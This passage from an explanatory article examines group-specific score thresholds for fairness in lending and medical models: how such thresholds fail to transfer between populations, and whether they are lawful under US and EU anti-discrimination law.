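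The assumption about features is easy to violate. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that becomes more common in one group because doctors adopt diagnostic criteria that fit the group better. The new criteria may also add milder cases, which would change the features of the sick patients. Similarly, a recession may cause defaults mainly among people with weak credit files, which would change the mix of scores among those who still repay.

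### When scores change among people with the same outcome

If the scores of qualified people change, the true positive rate changes too, even if the base rate stays the same. Suppose the lender expands into a region where credit files leave out rent payments, so 50 of group 2's repayers score 0.3 instead of 0.5. The group's true positive rate falls from 78.6% to 66.7%. Without outcomes from the new region, the lender might not notice how far the rate has fallen, because estimating it from the scores gives 74.4%.

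Medical models face a change in population when they move between hospitals. For the 117 chest X-ray models in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, the racial gap in false positive rates at a shared threshold depended on the hospital. At one hospital, the gap was significant in 107 models, with a median of 12 percentage points. At the other, it was significant in 54, with a median of 6 points. No model had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital.

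The study did not test separate thresholds, but thresholds that removed the difference at the first hospital might well overcorrect at the second. Some of the contrast may come from the mix of patients, since all 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from one hospital and 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from the other.

The way staff take an X-ray can also matter. The same paper cites work by Lotter, who reduced a racial difference in missed diagnoses by setting separate thresholds for each X-ray view. A hospital that uses the views in different proportions could therefore have a different racial gap, even with the same model and equally sick patients.

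More direct evidence comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who tested models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology. Models they corrected to be fair on the original kind of data were not consistently fair on new datasets. Their corrections were not limited to thresholds, so the results don't show how often thresholds in particular fail to transfer.

A hospital that adopts a model therefore needs to check its thresholds against confirmed diagnoses from its own patients, with enough cases in each group to keep sampling error small. Scores alone are not enough, since a group could score lower than at the original hospital either because fewer of its members are sick or because the scanner makes the same disease harder to detect. In the first case the old thresholds still give equal true positive rates, but in the second the hospital would miss more sick patients in that group.

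## Is it lawful to use different thresholds for different groups?

A lender with separate thresholds uses each applicant's group to choose the cut-off when it makes the decision. When the lender with two groups of 1,000 closes its gap, it refuses people in group 1 with a score of 0.5 and accepts nearly everyone in group 2 with the same score. If the groups are races, a refused applicant can correctly say that someone of another race with the same score would have got the loan.

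Whether separate thresholds are lawful depends on the country, the kind of decision and the attribute that defines the groups. Under American law, using different thresholds for different groups is called disparate treatment. Under the same law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it harms one group much more than others without a good enough reason. Separate thresholds can reduce a disparate impact, but only by treating people differently by group.

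### Hiring in the United States

In hiring, Section 703(l) of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, which Congress added in 1991, explicitly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids adjusting scores or otherwise altering results on that basis, so an employer can't get round the ban by adding 0.2 to every score in one group and keeping a single cut-off.

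Congress was reacting to "race norming". Public employment offices had been reporting job-seekers' scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within their own racial group. An employer that took everyone above the 70th percentile would accept about the same share of each group, which is demographic parity. But the ban makes no exception for cut-offs that equalise true positive rates instead.

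The section doesn't settle whether a model that ranks résumés is an "employment related test". If it isn't, Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment still applies.

One appeals court has allowed different cut-offs by sex. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the FBI's fitness test required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. A man who did 29 sued, partly under section 703(l). The court held that an employer may set different standards if they reflect physiological differences and demand the same level of fitness from both sexes. An employer probably could not extend this argument to race, or to a score that already means the same thing in both groups.

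### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has no equivalent of section 703(l). Its main rule, in the U.S. Code's *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*, forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. That rule doesn't mention scores or cut-offs.

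Regulation B, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) rule implementing the act, is more specific. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from taking a prohibited basis into account in any system of evaluating creditworthiness, apart from listed exceptions. A separate paragraph bars them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. A lender that looks up an applicant's race to choose a threshold seems to break both rules. The CFPB's notice on the latest changes to the regulation, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), supports this reading, stating that directly considering a prohibited basis when evaluating an application would typically be disparate treatment.

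Age is different because a creditor may favour applicants aged 62 or over. A statistically sound scoring system may also use age as a predictor if it doesn't count against these applicants. A creditor whose model has a low true positive rate for them could therefore lower their threshold. It could not set a lower threshold for younger applicants, because it must treat older applicants at least as favourably. The regulation also allows a separate scorecard for a narrow age range, such as applicants in their twenties, based on whatever predicts repayment at that age. Unlike a separate threshold, a separate scorecard can improve the ranking within the group.

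Until 2026, a for-profit lender could use a special purpose credit program to do something close to lowering its threshold by race or sex. It had to write a plan for serving a class of people who probably wouldn't get credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms, and it could require participants to share a characteristic such as race. According to the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, creditors can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as the required characteristic.

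### The end of the "effects test"

The same set of changes removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The CFPB issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, and it took effect on 21 July, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes it. The old regulation said that a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. The new text says that ECOA provides no such "effects test".

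The CFPB argues that ECOA has no wording that refers to the effects of an action, unlike other statutes under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The Fair Housing Act, for example, includes the phrase "otherwise make unavailable". Opponents replied that Congress took ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law, and that, according to a 1976 Senate report, courts were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices.

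The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two appeals courts have assumed that it does and two have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds.

The rule may not survive in its present form. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs. This is the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

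The change does not make separate thresholds more lawful, because disparate treatment was illegal under the old regulation and still is. It affects lenders that use one threshold for everybody. Such a lender with a gap of 22.7 points used to risk a federal claim under ECOA if a less disparate model would have served it equally well. If the new reading stands, that risk now comes mainly from the Fair Housing Act, for mortgages, and from some states' laws.

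Avoiding one kind of liability can expose a lender to the other. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices. Setting separate thresholds by race would be the clearest example of such a choice.

### The European Union

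European law has one set of rules for collecting data on people's groups and another for treating the groups differently. Article 10(5) of the AI Act is about collecting data. It allows providers of high-risk systems, including those that score people for credit or screen job applicants, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass them on, and delete them once the bias has been corrected. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them.

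This permission suits testing and development. A lender with separate thresholds needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it uses the model, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. That would let more organisations process group data to examine their models for bias, but it would not give them permission to base decisions on group membership.

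Equality law governs the decision itself. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. The directive covers jobs and publicly available goods and services, and a 2004 directive applies a similar rule to sex discrimination in goods and services. Fairlearn's user guide warns that someone might argue that ThresholdOptimizer's separate rules are direct discrimination. That argument is strong if two applicants with the same calibrated score are in a comparable situation.

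A lender might argue that a lower threshold for one group is positive action. The Race Equality Directive lets member states maintain or adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race or ethnic origin. Because this provision refers to member states, a lender acting alone may not be able to rely on it.

The EU's Court of Justice has also kept positive action within limits, in cases about jobs and sex:

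- ***Kalanke* (1995):** The court rejected a rule that automatically gave priority to women who were as well qualified as the men they competed with.
- ***Marschall* (1997):** It accepted a similar priority because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances.
- ***Abrahamsson* (2000):** It rejected a rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

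A fixed lower threshold for one group applies automatically, and it can accept someone with a score of 0.5 while refusing someone in another group with 0.6. That looks more like the rules the court rejected than the one it accepted. But applying these cases to credit is an inference, because loans differ from jobs. A lender with enough money can accept one applicant without refusing another.

### Unequal treatment or a correction?

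Singh and colleagues, who are computer scientists, state flatly that separate thresholds are illegal disparate treatment in credit and employment. Their claim is better supported for employment tests, where the statute specifically mentions cut-off scores, than for credit, where it depends on how one reads a general ban on discrimination. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, by contrast, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race inside an algorithm is not always disparate treatment, for example when race determines which other traits the algorithm uses. Her example is closer to using a separate scorecard for each group than a separate threshold.

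Defenders of separate thresholds argue that they correct a score that works less well for one group. The strength of this argument depends on what is wrong with the score. Suppose the model overlooks rent payments, so people in group 2 with a score of 0.5 repay 70% of the time. Thresholds of 0.7 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2 then require the same chance of repayment from everyone, and a single threshold would hold group 2 to a higher standard. Doctors reason similarly when they diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men. A critic can accept all this and still object that the lender is using each applicant's race, which Regulation B forbids whatever the reason.

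The defence is weaker if the score is calibrated in both groups, as this lender's is. The argument for a lower threshold in group 2 then has to be that the lender turns away repayers in that group, taken as a whole, more often. But group 1 also has 100 repayers with a score of 0.5, and each of them can make the same complaint as a repayer in group 2. The method of Hardt and colleagues sets different thresholds whether or not the score is calibrated in both groups, so describing it as a correction doesn't establish that it corrects an error in a particular case.

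The CFPB also raises a constitutional concern, that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in a 2009 case that such rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". Some commenters on the proposed rule replied that credit, unlike university admission, is not a competition for a fixed number of places. That is true of a lender with plenty of money, but when the lender here could afford only 900 loans, about 68 fewer repayers in group 1 received loans under equal opportunity.

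### Working with one threshold

A lender that has to treat every score alike can still choose where to put the threshold, as Singh and colleagues do, though they concede that separate thresholds can give better trade-offs. For the lender with two groups of 1,000, these are the options:

| Threshold for everybody | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 2 | Gap | Expected profit |
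|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43.5% | 21.4% | 22.1 points | $120,000 |
| 0.7 | 77.4% | 54.8% | 22.7 points | $170,000 |
| 0.5 | 93.5% | 78.6% | 15.0 points | $130,000 |
| 0.3 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 5.5 points | $40,000 |

Separate thresholds removed the gap and left a profit of $151,000. A single threshold of 0.5 leaves the lender less profit and still leaves a gap of 15 points, because it also approves the 200 people in group 1 with that score. But it helps qualified people in both groups, and nobody can complain of being held to a different cut-off.

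Another option is to use group data only in development. The lender trains several models, measures each one's gap on test records, and picks one that predicts well and has a small gap. Every applicant then faces the same model and threshold. The lender can no longer choose the size of the gap, since it can only pick from the models it has. With as few repayers as the first invented bank had, sampling error alone could move the measured gap by 14 points, so the smallest gap among 50 models might be due to chance. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model's gap again on fresh records.

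American law allows some testing of this kind. Under Regulation B, a creditor may hold some information only for a "self-test" of its own compliance and may not use it to evaluate applicants. But when lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' groups to check their results, it declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

Choosing a model because it narrows a racial gap may also carry some legal risk. Under the CFPB's new official comment, neutral criteria are still unlawful if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and the creditor designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. A lender that chooses the less disparate of two equally accurate models can answer that its criteria predict repayment and aren't proxies. This is harder to argue for versions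 of the threshold method that estimate an applicant's group from other features at decision time, because they use that estimate to adjust the threshold.

Training with a fairness penalty also keeps group membership out of the final decision, but some members of group 2 may lose loans, as with any rule that can't use group membership.

Better data on repayment avoid most of these problems. If rent records separated repayers from defaulters in group 2 as well as the loan officer's review did, the gap would again fall to 3.6 points, with a threshold of 0.7 for everyone. The lender would have to collect the records for all applicants, since collecting them only for group 2 would itself treat the groups differently. If the records were just as informative about group 1, the gap would still be 16.5 points.
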